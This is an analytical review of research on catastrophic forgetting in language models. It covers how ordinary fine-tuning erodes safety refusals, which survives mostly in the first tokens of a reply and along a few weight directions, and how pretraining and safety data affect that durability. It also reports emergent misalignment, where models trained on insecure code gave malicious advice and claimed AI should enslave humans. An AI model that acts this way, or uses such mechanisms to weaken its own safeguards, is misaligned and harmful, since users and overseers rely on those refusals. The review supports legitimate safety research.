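A forgetting benchmark tests a model, fine-tunes it and tests it again. Some benchmarks fine-tune on one task, while others train on several tasks in turn and retest the earlier ones. With several tasks, forgetting is the model's best earlier score on a task minus its final score, averaged over all tasks except the last. Suppose a model reaches 90% on task A and 80% on task B, and after learning task C it scores 70% on A and 74% on B. Its forgetting is (20 + 6)/2 = 13 points. Many benchmarks also report *learning accuracy*, the average of the model's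 scores on each task immediately after training on it, because forgetting can be low simply because the model learned little.

Average scores can hide forgetting. In this invented example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning:

| | Right afterward | Wrong afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 45 | 15 |
| Wrong before | 15 | 25 |

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count lost and gained answers separately in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, because a model can lose a quarter of the answers it used to get right and still have the same average accuracy if it gains as many new ones. If the gains are in algebra and the losses are in medicine, the gains don't help someone who asks about medicine.

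Harmon and colleagues also correct for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among *k* options, and its accuracy is *a*, it gets (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of the questions right by luck. With four options and 60% accuracy, that is 13.3%. The researchers multiply this share by the error rate after fine-tuning and subtract the result from the raw forgetting. If that error rate is 40%, 15 points of raw forgetting become 9.7.

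This correction is probably too small, because a fresh guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time, not 40%. A model that knew the same answers before and after, and guessed again on the rest, would lose 10 points by chance, and the correction would remove only 5.3 of them. The error may be smaller in practice, since models often repeat their guesses. After correction, INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that seems to have changed little in its last stage of training, lost 1.3% of the answers and gained 1.4%.

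### Pretrained and untrained networks

Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic comparison in *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*. They trained a small language model, DistilBERT, and a small image classifier, ResNet-18, on sequences of tasks, starting each network from either pretrained or random weights.

| Tasks learned in turn | Forgetting from random weights | Forgetting from pretrained weights |
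|---|---|---|
| Five pairs of topics from one question-and-answer site | 26.4 points | 9.5 points |
| Five different text datasets | 36.7 points | 16.7 points |
| Five groups of classes from one image dataset | 23.7 points | 7.1 points |
| Five different image datasets | 51.5 points | 38.3 points |

On the question-and-answer topics, learning accuracy was 94.2% starting from random weights and 95.2% starting from pretrained ones, so the pretrained model's lower forgetting was not due to learning less. For the image classifier, the team removed 267 pretraining classes that resembled classes in CIFAR-100, the source of the five groups, so exposure to those specific classes can't explain the benefit of pretraining in that test.

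The pretrained networks forgot more when the sequence contained different datasets. These sequences also differed from the uniform ones in difficulty and amount of data, so variety may not be the only cause. The variety here was in the later tasks. Mehta and colleagues examined variety in pretraining by comparing BERT-base with RoBERTa-base, a language model of similar size that was pretrained on more varied text.

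| Model | Forgetting, 5 tasks | Final accuracy, 5 tasks | Forgetting, 15 tasks | Final accuracy, 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 13.6 points | 67.6% | 19.2 points | 52.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 9.5 points | 71.4% | 21.0 points | 55.5% |

They concluded that diverse pretraining text plays a vital role in reducing forgetting, but their results support this only for the shorter sequence. On 15 tasks, RoBERTa forgot slightly more than BERT but finished ahead because it had initially learned the tasks better. When both models replayed one stored example per class, they forgot about the same amount, 15.3 and 15.7 points.

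Even the result on five tasks doesn't separate the effect of breadth from that of other changes. RoBERTa's developers used about ten times as much text as BERT's, trained for longer and dropped one of BERT's two training objectives, any of which could have made RoBERTa more durable.

### Flat minima

Mehta and colleagues explain the benefit of pretraining with the picture of a valley that Watts and colleagues later used, but they apply it to the tasks learned in fine-tuning. A pretrained network tends to settle in a wide, flat part of the valley for each new task, so learning the next task does less damage.

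To test this, the team measured how much the loss could rise within a small distance of the final weights. For the five image datasets, this sharpness score was 2.1 without pretraining and 0.1 with it. For the five text datasets, pretraining reduced sharpness by only 13%, or by 40% over a neighborhood twice as wide, but it reduced forgetting by more than half. Flatness may therefore explain less of the benefit for language than for images.

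A more direct test kept the pretraining data the same. The team pretrained image classifiers on photographs of house numbers, using either sharpness-aware minimization, which favors flat minima, or a method that favors sharp ones. Both groups reached about 92% accuracy, but the maximum curvature of the loss was about four times as high in the sharp group. The networks then learned pairs of handwritten digits in turn. Forgetting was 4.3 points in the flat group and 7.6 in the sharp group, though results varied widely with the order of the digits.

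Networks can gain some of this protection without any real data. Rescaling random starting weights, using only noise as input, reduced forgetting on the digits from 17.6 to 9.8 points. A model may therefore forget less for reasons other than the content of its pretraining data.

### Lost and gained answers in released models

Harmon and colleagues used 12 public benchmarks to compare nearly 30 released language models with the models they were trained from. One was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which Alibaba made by further pretraining Qwen2.5-7B on a large collection of code. After correction for guessing, it had lost correct answers on 7.6% of the questions and gained them on 6.2%. The gains offset most of the losses, so average accuracy showed little of the forgetting.

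Losses can also concentrate in particular subjects. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 10.8% of answers overall and gained 11.4%, but on questions about sports and films it lost 25.3% and gained only 3.9%. On mathematics, it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%.

Training an instruction-tuned model on a small set of worked reasoning examples usually caused little forgetting. With large reasoning datasets, the share of answers lost ranged from 1.3% for INTELLECT-2 to 28.8% for OpenMath2, a version of Llama trained on mathematics. Variety in the later data may have reduced forgetting. Of two models built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OpenThinker3, which was trained on several domains, lost 8.4% of answers, while a Nemotron model trained on code lost 17.7%. But Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results across all the models trained on large reasoning datasets.

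Some of the lost answers were failures of format. The knowledge was often still in the model, though a user would still notice the failure. When asked who was president, a model trained on code might reply with a program that contained the answer. Other models gave a number when the test required the letter of an option. For the models with continued pretraining, measured forgetting was much larger with a plain chat prompt than with a prompt that included worked examples.

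### Changes that accuracy does not reveal

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) define forgetting more broadly, as any harmful change in a model's abilities, default behavior or reliability in following instructions. They trained seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on legal or medical data and tested them with 28 adapted benchmarks. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by 0.4% on a standard knowledge test and by 0.7% on an instruction-following test, but its score for handling different languages fell by 16.4%.

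Among the training methods, supervised training on instructions and answers caused the most damage. *Direct preference optimization*, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers, caused much less. Under matched training conditions, the average change was −12.7% for supervised training and −2.7% for preference training. Some of these changes may not be harmful. For example, the supervised models gave much shorter answers, which some users would prefer.

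Thede and colleagues also tested whether general data would do less damage than legal data. They replaced the legal mixture with an equally large sample from Tülu 3 and kept other settings the same. General data preserved some abilities better and others worse. The legal mixture included a large share of general examples, which reduced the contrast, but removing those examples also had mixed effects. These experiments varied the post-training data, so they don't test the breadth of pretraining.

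### Divergence from the original model

Why would the training method matter so much? Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how far a model's answers on the *new* task move from those of the original model. They measure this with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, averaged over prompts from the new task:

*D* = Σ π₀(*y*) × ln(π₀(*y*)/π(*y*)),

where π₀(*y*) and π(*y*) are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to answer *y*.

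Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The two fine-tuned models below are equally accurate, but one has moved much further from the original.

| Model | A | B | C | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, keeps its preference for A | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned, switches to B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

In *on-policy* reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it writes itself. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the model initially gives A about three times as often as B. Rewarding both roughly preserves that ratio. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers from another source, and if those are all B, it trains the model away from A even though A is also correct.

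In their main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use with dozens of combinations of settings, then compared the best trade-offs each training method achieved between learning and forgetting. Reinforcement learning left older abilities nearly unchanged as the model improved on the new task, whereas supervised fine-tuning reached similar success only with substantial forgetting. Hu and colleagues reported a similar advantage for reinforcement learning in robots.

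The team tested the explanation with a small network pretrained to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They then trained it further on digits alone. Divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights moved. In language models, divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

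The team then trained the small network on supervised labels chosen to keep divergence as low as possible, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that the advantage comes from the answers used in training rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The penalty for wrong answers is not the main cause either, because a language model trained only on its own correct answers did about as well as one that also received penalties.

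There is also a proof that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning finds the successful model closest to the original, but it uses the divergence with the two models swapped and assumes a mathematical structure that neural networks generally lack. Results from released models also indicate that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee protection against forgetting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was trained with reinforcement learning and still lost 21.4% of the answers in the tests by Harmon and colleagues. They saw no clear difference between the two methods across their reasoning models.

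Divergence could also help test whether broad pretraining reduces the change that a new task requires, but Shenfeld and colleagues did not vary pretraining.

### Do larger models forget less?

*Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, by Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), tested networks with up to about 100 million weights. Larger networks forgot less if they had been pretrained, but not if they started from random weights, according to *The Importance of Being Lazy*, by Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025). Harmon and colleagues contrast this result with *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs During Continual Fine-tuning* (2025), which reported that larger models forgot more, in the range from 1 to 7 billion weights.

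Whether larger BERT models forget less can depend on the test. Mehta and colleagues compared versions with 66, 110 and 336 million weights, all pretrained on the same text. On five tasks, the larger models forgot less, with losses of 16.7, 13.6 and 10.2 points, respectively. On 15 tasks, they forgot more, with losses of 18.8, 19.2 and 23.4 points. However, the larger models had also learned more on the 15 tasks, and each version lost roughly 30% of its learning accuracy.

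Among newer models, Harmon and colleagues mostly found less forgetting in larger ones. The table shows the percentage of answers lost, corrected for guessing. The figures in parentheses give this loss as a share of the answers the earlier model knew, estimated with the same correction.

| Earlier model and later training | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, more pretraining on code | 6.8 (13%) | 7.6 (13%) | 8.0 (11%) | 6.4 (9%) |
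| Qwen2.5, instruction tuning | 8.5 (17%) | 8.2 (14%) | 8.0 (11%) | 6.7 (9%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, instruction tuning | 13.0 (27%) | 10.9 (19%) | 8.9 (13%) | 8.4 (12%) |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, small reasoning dataset | – | 7.7 (12%) | 5.3 (7%) | 3.9 (5%) |

The first row shows no clear trend in percentage points, but in every row the share of known answers lost falls as model size increases. Some of this decline may be an artifact, because smaller models guess more and so more of their chance losses remain after the correction.

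Other studies found no benefit from model size. Thede and colleagues saw no consistent relationship between size and forgetting in models with 4 to 80 billion weights. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on chemistry questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the tradeoff between learning and forgetting was the same, and all three models lost a great deal of their general abilities when they reached high accuracy on the new task. This test covered only supervised fine-tuning on one task.

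These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Harmon and colleagues compared models as developers had released them, without matching their success on the new task. A larger model may forget less there because it needs less change to perform well. Shenfeld and colleagues compared forgetting at many levels of success on the new task, which removes much of that advantage.

Spare capacity is another possible reason for the disagreement. Marek and colleagues pretrained their two six-million-weight networks on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their predictions on text the networks had generated. The network pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. The one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight had little spare capacity, so it got worse at English as it learned Spanish.

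They also found that larger networks forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. But a larger network needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so this comparison varies both network size and the amount of pretraining data. Comparisons within released model families have a similar problem, because models trained on the same number of tokens still differ in tokens per weight. If every Qwen2.5 model trained on about 18 trillion tokens, the 3B version saw roughly 6,000 per weight and the 32B version fewer than 600. The larger model's advantage could come from its spare capacity, as Marek and colleagues would predict. But in their experiments, even networks with equal size and equal pretraining loss forgot different amounts, depending on the learning rates in pretraining and fine-tuning.

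Graldi and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how much a network's features change. They trained image classifiers of different widths from random weights on a sequence of tasks. In a common setup, wider networks' features change less during training, and these networks forgot less. When the team adjusted the setup so that features changed equally at every width, wider networks no longer forgot less. Long training and high learning rates also make features change more, which could explain why some studies find a benefit from size and others don't. It is uncertain whether this carries over to pretrained language models, whose features are already useful before fine-tuning begins.

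Larger networks may also have more capacity to keep different kinds of data separate. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026), small image networks that first trained on randomly labeled pictures later had trouble learning a real task. Wider networks had much less trouble, and the units most active on the early data overlapped less with those most active on the later task. This result is about learning a new task rather than retaining an old one, but less overlap should also make it easier to change one behavior without damaging another.

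### Breadth across model families

The tests by Thede and colleagues allow a rough check of whether breadth predicts retention, and the results only partly match. After supervised legal training, scores on multilingual tests fell by up to 29.4% in Llama models but hardly changed in Gemma models. This fits the idea that breadth helps, since Llama 3.1's pretraining emphasized eight languages and Gemma 3's included more than 140. But the Qwen models also lost much of their multilingual ability, even though Qwen3's pretraining covered 119 languages. Even a perfect match would be ambiguous, because training on more languages exposes a model specifically to the skills these tests measure.

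The ranking of families also changes with the behavior. Gemma models kept their multilingual skills, but their willingness to attempt requests with missing details fell by 54.9%. Their answers also became 39% shorter by one measure, compared with 3% for Qwen. No single ranking of pretraining breadth could account for both patterns. All the models had the same training settings, so the learning rate may also have suited some families poorly.

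Comparing models of the same size within one family removes differences in architecture. Qwen2.5-Coder differs from Qwen2.5 mainly in its additional pretraining, mostly on code. Harmon and colleagues found that the Coder models lost more during instruction tuning at all four sizes. The gap was 4.5 points at 3 billion weights and 1.7 points at 32 billion. The narrower data in late pretraining may have made the Coder models' general knowledge more fragile, but the longer pretraining may also have done so. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining had this effect in small models. The developers probably also used different instruction data for the two lines, with more programming in the Coder version.

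## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that training on harmless data can accidentally weaken the refusals that developers add after pretraining, which some people also remove on purpose. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. GPT-3.5's harmful-response rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, a similar collection, did slightly less damage to both.

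Protection against requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than protection against other kinds. The team suggested that either the developers' safety data or the pretraining data might favor some categories, but tested neither idea. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data limited GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate to 19.7%, still more than three times its rate before fine-tuning.

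### Which data do damage, and how fast

Cao and colleagues have since made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets. On the seven main models, Alpaca raised the harmful-response rate by at least 10 points in all 21 LoRA runs. Dolly did so in 18 of 21, and Code Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15. Medical exam questions never did, and GSM8K did so only in OLMo 2. Runs that were identical except for their random seed differed by as much as 26 points, so small differences between single runs mean little.

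Full fine-tuning weakened safety training more than LoRA did. After training on instructions, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests in the LoRA runs and 54% to 84% in the full fine-tuning runs.

Fine-tuning on very little data can be enough to weaken safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained two chat models on about 10,000 extra safety examples, after which neither model complied with any harmful request in the test. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, with five passes through the data. The table also shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

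| Model and method | Harmful-response rate: before, after 100, after 5,000 | MMLU: before, after 100, after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 0%, 59.6%, 67.6% | 63.1%, 47.2%, 27.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 0%, 11.0%, 31.2% | 63.1%, 65.3%, 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 0%, 67.5%, 57.6% | 73.7%, 68.7%, 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 0%, 2.5%, 16.7% | 73.7%, 73.8%, 70.5% |

With full fine-tuning, the first 100 examples, only 25 weight updates, did most of the damage. Between 100 and 5,000 examples, the rate rose a little in Llama and fell in Qwen. This plateau is hard to interpret because by then Llama was answering the four-option MMLU questions barely better than chance. Such a model may struggle to write a useful answer to any request, harmful or not. In the LoRA runs, which kept nearly all the models' knowledge, the rate rose more slowly and didn't plateau.

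### Why refusals fail so quickly

Guo and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model what harmful requests look like, and that safety training only connects that knowledge to refusing. They call this connection *routing*. In their account, routing depends on a few sensitive directions in the weights near the output, so a handful of updates can break it without erasing the knowledge.

Their most persuasive evidence is how easily refusals come back. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples were enough to return the harmful-response rate to 0%, and after training on 5,000, it took 50. Starting each reply with a fixed apology, without changing any weights, cut Llama's rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. The apology can't have taught the model which requests are dangerous, so the model could probably still recognize them after fine-tuning.

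The evidence for the exact location is weaker. Guo and colleagues measured how sharply the probability of a refusal responds to small changes in the weights. In the last layer, this sharpness rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, while the same measure for science questions rose 1.2-fold. But the gradient behind the measure is small when a model is almost certain to refuse and grows as refusal becomes less likely, so sharpness would rise whenever refusals weaken, whatever the cause.

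The team also copied the final layer's internal state from the safety-trained model into the damaged one, at the position just before the reply's first word. This restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal had over compliance. But the final layer's state nearly determines the next word, so this copy would have worked wherever the damage began. Copying the states of earlier layers had less effect, which is better evidence that the late layers contribute.

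Cao and colleagues tested directly whether fine-tuned models still internally distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained *linear probes*, classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's features, to tell the two apart in each original chat model, then applied the same probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

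The difference appeared a few tokens later, at the last formatting token before the reply. In models whose refusals had weakened by at least 10 points, the median separation there fell to 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the other models. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, a request for help robbing a bank scored 1.02 in the original Llama-3.1-8B. The request scored 0.52 after training on Alpaca, when the model complied, and 1.01 after training on GSM8K, when the model refused.

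These results support the idea of a broken connection, but not that the break is only near the output. In five of the eight models, the change was already visible halfway through the layers. A probe also shows only that a model contains information, not that the model uses it.

Pretraining that improves a model's general understanding of harm may do little to preserve refusals, because the models in these tests still had that understanding when they stopped refusing. To help, different pretraining data would have to strengthen the link between recognizing a dangerous request and declining it, or reduce how much fine-tuning on everyday instructions disturbs that link.

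### The first words of a reply

The token where the probes found the change is where the model predicts the first word of its reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how replies begin. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the team compared chat models with their pretrained versions on harmful text, the predictions differed most at the first few tokens.

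A pretrained model can already complete a refusal once it has begun. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when its replies had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore succeed by making such openings likely, without changing much of what follows. Fine-tuning on Alpaca trains the model to open with a direct answer, which may explain why fine-tuning on instructions weakens safety training more than fine-tuning on exam questions does.

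To test the explanation, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models with a penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens, and a much weaker one for later tokens. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started with a harmful-response rate of 1.5%, were:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful-response rate: ordinary, penalized | Score on the new task: ordinary, penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4%, 3.2% | 51.7, 50.1 |
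| Database queries | 15.4%, 3.2% | 99.1, 98.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.3%, 2.0% | 41.7, 37.4 |

Protecting the opening of each reply prevented most of the erosion, with little loss of performance except in mathematics. Gemma-1.1-7B hardly needed this protection, since its rate of harmful replies stayed below 3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The method works only if whoever does the fine-tuning agrees to use it. The team also tested a remedy that developers could apply earlier. They trained Llama to return to a refusal even after a reply had started badly, and this too reduced the damage from later harmless training.

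*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* offers a mathematical reason for the importance of openings. A small change in the model's scores for the next token alters the overall chance of a safe reply in proportion to

probability of reaching this point × *p*₊ × *p*₋,

where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the chances, from this point, that the reply will turn out safe or unsafe. Every reply passes through the first token, but few share any particular tenth one. The product *p*₊*p*₋ is also largest while the outcome is still open. If a model has a 90% chance of replying safely before it starts, the product is 0.09. If the words "I cannot" raise that chance to 99.9%, the product falls to 0.001, and the same change in scores matters about 90 times less.

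### A few directions in the weights

Refusals may also be fragile because safety training changes the weights mainly along a few directions. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, subtracted the weights of pretrained Llama-2-7B from those of a version they had trained for safety, then decomposed each matrix of differences into directions ordered by size. Each matrix has thousands of directions, but adding only the six largest from each to the pretrained model brought its harmful-response rate within one percentage point of the safety-trained model's.

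After fine-tuning on GSM8K, these leading directions made up a smaller share of the total change from the pretrained weights. Perin and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning counteracts them. But movement in other directions would also shrink their share, even if fine-tuning didn't affect the safety directions.

An intervention by Perin and colleagues gives stronger support. Before fine-tuning, they enlarged the six directions to 2.25 times their size, without further training. The harmful-response rate was then 7% instead of 52% after fine-tuning on Dolly, 9% instead of 32% after Alpaca, and 0% instead of 11% after GSM8K, where math accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The modified model may start further from the point where it would comply with harmful requests, so the same update may no longer be enough to get it there. Perin and colleagues add that it sits in a flatter region,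 where small changes to the weights reduce safety less.

This explanation and the one about opening words could both be true, since a change in a few directions of the weights could be what makes apologetic openings likely.

### Safety data that resemble the later task

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) report in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that durability also depends on how closely the safety data resemble the later fine-tuning data. They trained the base Llama-2-7B model on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus a set of safety examples. This set contained either the examples whose features were most similar to those of the later task, the least similar examples, or a random selection. The table gives harmful-response rates. The starting rates for the most and least similar sets are averages over four later tasks.

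| Safety examples | Before | After Alpaca | After dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 most similar | 21.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3% | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

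The least similar set always did better than the most similar one, by three to seven points. This fits the kernel analysis, in which an update changes old answers more when old and new examples overlap. But the effect is small compared with the variation between seeds that Cao and colleagues found, and the random set did worst with 1,000 examples and Alpaca.

The largest gap on a harmless task, 10.3 points, came from a model with 13 billion weights trained on dialogue summaries. Part of that gap probably existed before fine-tuning, when the models with the least similar safety data had a harmful-response rate about six points lower on average.

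### Does more or broader safety data help?

More safety data generally leaves a model safer after fine-tuning. Perin and colleagues trained versions of Llama-2-7B on 22,500 to 65,600 examples from one collection of human preferences, then fine-tuned each version on GSM8K. The version trained on the fewest examples complied with 33% of 100 harmful requests, and the one trained on the most with 15%. They varied only the amount of data, although a larger sample will also contain somewhat more varied examples. A later test of the 65,600-example version on the same task gave the 11% mentioned above instead of 15%, so these rates are uncertain by a few points.

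In the experiment by Hsiung and colleagues, more safety data lowered the model's final rate of complying with harmful requests much more than it reduced the rise during fine-tuning. Training on dialogue summaries raised the rate by 27.0 points after safety training on 1,000 random examples, and by 26.3 points after safety training on all 7,774. The model trained on the larger set ended 19 points safer almost entirely because it had started 18 points safer. On Alpaca, the rise did shrink, from 34.7 points to 29.0. In the model with 13 billion weights, the benefit of a smaller amount of safety data could disappear entirely. After training on Alpaca, versions with 5,000 random safety examples complied with 53.3% of harmful requests, compared with 49.7% for versions with none.

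In a comparison by Guo and colleagues, Llama and Qwen chat models refused every test request after extra training on either 256 or about 10,000 safety examples. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama complied with 85.7% of requests if it had been trained on the smaller safety set and 59.6% if it had been trained on the larger one. For Qwen, the rates were 72.4% and 67.5%. The standard chat versions, which had no extra safety training, ended at 75.4% for Llama and 63.6% for Qwen, so the smaller set was worse than none. The two sets seem to have differed in content, so size may not explain the whole difference. Two models that both refuse everything can also differ in how close they are to complying.

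*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* has the best test of variety at this stage, and it found that safety lasted longer after training on more varied safe answers. All four training sets used the same harmful requests, so only the answers varied. The narrowest set repeated one short sentence. For the most varied set, a language model wrote answers and then rewrote them in ten styles, from playful to technical. Those answers probably contained many more tokens, so the amount of training text differed too. The paper also measured safety on the same requests it used for training, so the results don't show whether variety protects refusals of unfamiliar requests. None of these studies held the number of safety examples fixed while varying how many kinds of danger the examples covered.

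### The same erosion in image generators

Safety training for an image generator usually tries to remove its ability to produce certain content, such as nudity or violence, instead of teaching it to refuse. Fine-tuning can weaken this kind of training too. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, applied eleven of them to Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open image generator, and then fine-tuned each version on harmless captioned pictures.

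They score robustness as

*R* = 1/(1 + e^Δ),

where Δ is the rise in the percentage of harmful images. By this formula, no change gives 0.5 and a rise of one point gives 0.27. After training on general photographs, four methods scored below 0.5, the lowest being 0.149. The other seven scored between 0.657 and 0.980, which would mean that they had become safer. But one of them would have had to cut its harmful images by a full percentage point from a starting rate of 0.2%, which is impossible. The scores make more sense if no change gives 1, in which case all eleven methods lost some safety. On either reading, the worst loss was only about two percentage points, far less than in the chat models, though with the formula in doubt the ranking is more dependable than the sizes.

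Image quality improved by the usual measure in all eleven versions, so a developer who checked only image quality would have thought the update was successful. LoRA weakened safety training less than full fine-tuning did for six of the methods, but those LoRA runs also made fewer passes through the data.

Captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi did more damage than general photographs with nine of the eleven safety methods. This suggests that low similarity to the safety data is not always protective. Every version came from the same pretrained generator, so the wide range of scores must come from the safety methods, not pretraining.

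### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also cause bad behavior that has little to do with the training topic. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models, including GPT-4o, to write code with security flaws without telling the user. When asked about unrelated subjects, the models sometimes gave malicious advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so it depended more on the apparent intent behind the code than on the code itself.

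Fine-tuning can make a model forget its refusals even when the new data are harmless. The model may then help with a dangerous request but otherwise behave normally. In emergent misalignment, the model learns something objectionable from the new data and applies it far too widely. It may, for example, volunteer bad advice in reply to an innocent question. Either problem can occur without the other, and a harmful-response rate could miss the second.

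*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, pretrained models that had received only light instruction training and had no post-trained refusals to lose. Training them on deliberately bad advice still made them give more harmful or unethical answers to a set of 44 test prompts. A short period of training on good advice then brought the rate of such answers back down.

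This recovery was incomplete, although it looked complete from the models' answers. The researchers compared the original Gemma model with versions trained on bad advice for 1,024 steps and then on good advice until their misalignment rate returned to near its original level. In all three runs, the retrained model still gave the tokens of the bad advice about 20% more probability, on average, than the original did. This remaining difference may explain why models in the same study relearned a lost behavior faster when they had first been trained on it for longer.

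## Safety behavior taught during pretraining

A few dozen weight updates on harmless data can undo the refusals a model learned in post-training. Several teams have therefore added safety behavior to the pretraining data as well, which is a form of specific exposure. Most of their experiments show that this makes the finished model behave better, but fewer show that the behavior survives later training on something else.

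### Labeling good and bad text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to teach safety behavior during pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, and wanted the models to avoid offensive text, personal information and Python code that breaks the standard style guide. Their most successful method, *conditional training*, keeps the unwanted text in the training data. An automatic scorer rates each sentence or line of code, and a "good" or "bad" marker goes in front of it. The model learns to predict both kinds of text, and a user gets the good kind by starting the output with the "good" marker.

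The average toxicity score of text the models generated fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with labels. Removing the low-scoring documents also reduced unwanted output, but on two of the three tasks it lowered general ability more than any other method compared. Korbak and colleagues concluded that undesirable text should stay in the data, as long as the model learns not to imitate it.

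Labeling throughout pretraining also worked better than labeling only the last half or the last tenth of the tokens. The scores for personal information were 0.0013, 0.0018 and 0.0023, respectively (lower is better). But the first model was trained on two to ten times as many labeled tokens as the others, so its advantage could come from the amount of labeled data rather than from starting earlier. The team later fine-tuned the models on language-understanding tasks and measured how well they learned those tasks, but didn't test whether they still avoided offensive text.

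### Refusals and moral lessons

Maini and colleagues did test whether the behavior lasts. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights and used a classifier to score web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They then changed the data in four ways:

- A language model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain the dangers. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child.
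- Text with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker refuses a harmful request.
- The language model turned those dialogues into articles about why the requested acts are wrong, which the team calls moral education.
- Unsafe passages received a special warning token at about 5% of positions.

A decoding method called SafeBeam uses the warning tokens. As the model writes, it keeps several candidate continuations, and SafeBeam discards the half most likely to have a warning token next.

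Before post-training, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts, and the safety-pretrained model 11%. Post-training then gave all the models similarly low rates, so a developer who tested them at that point would have seen little difference. The difference returned after fine-tuning on GSM8K:

| Pretraining data | Harmful-response rate after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
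| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues also added | 25.1% |
| Moral education also added | 20.0% |
| Warning tokens also added | about 8% |

This is the most direct evidence that specific exposure in pretraining can protect refusals from harmless fine-tuning. The size of the erosion is less certain, because Maini and colleagues describe the rates before fine-tuning on GSM8K as near zero but also write that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled, which would mean it started at about 10%.

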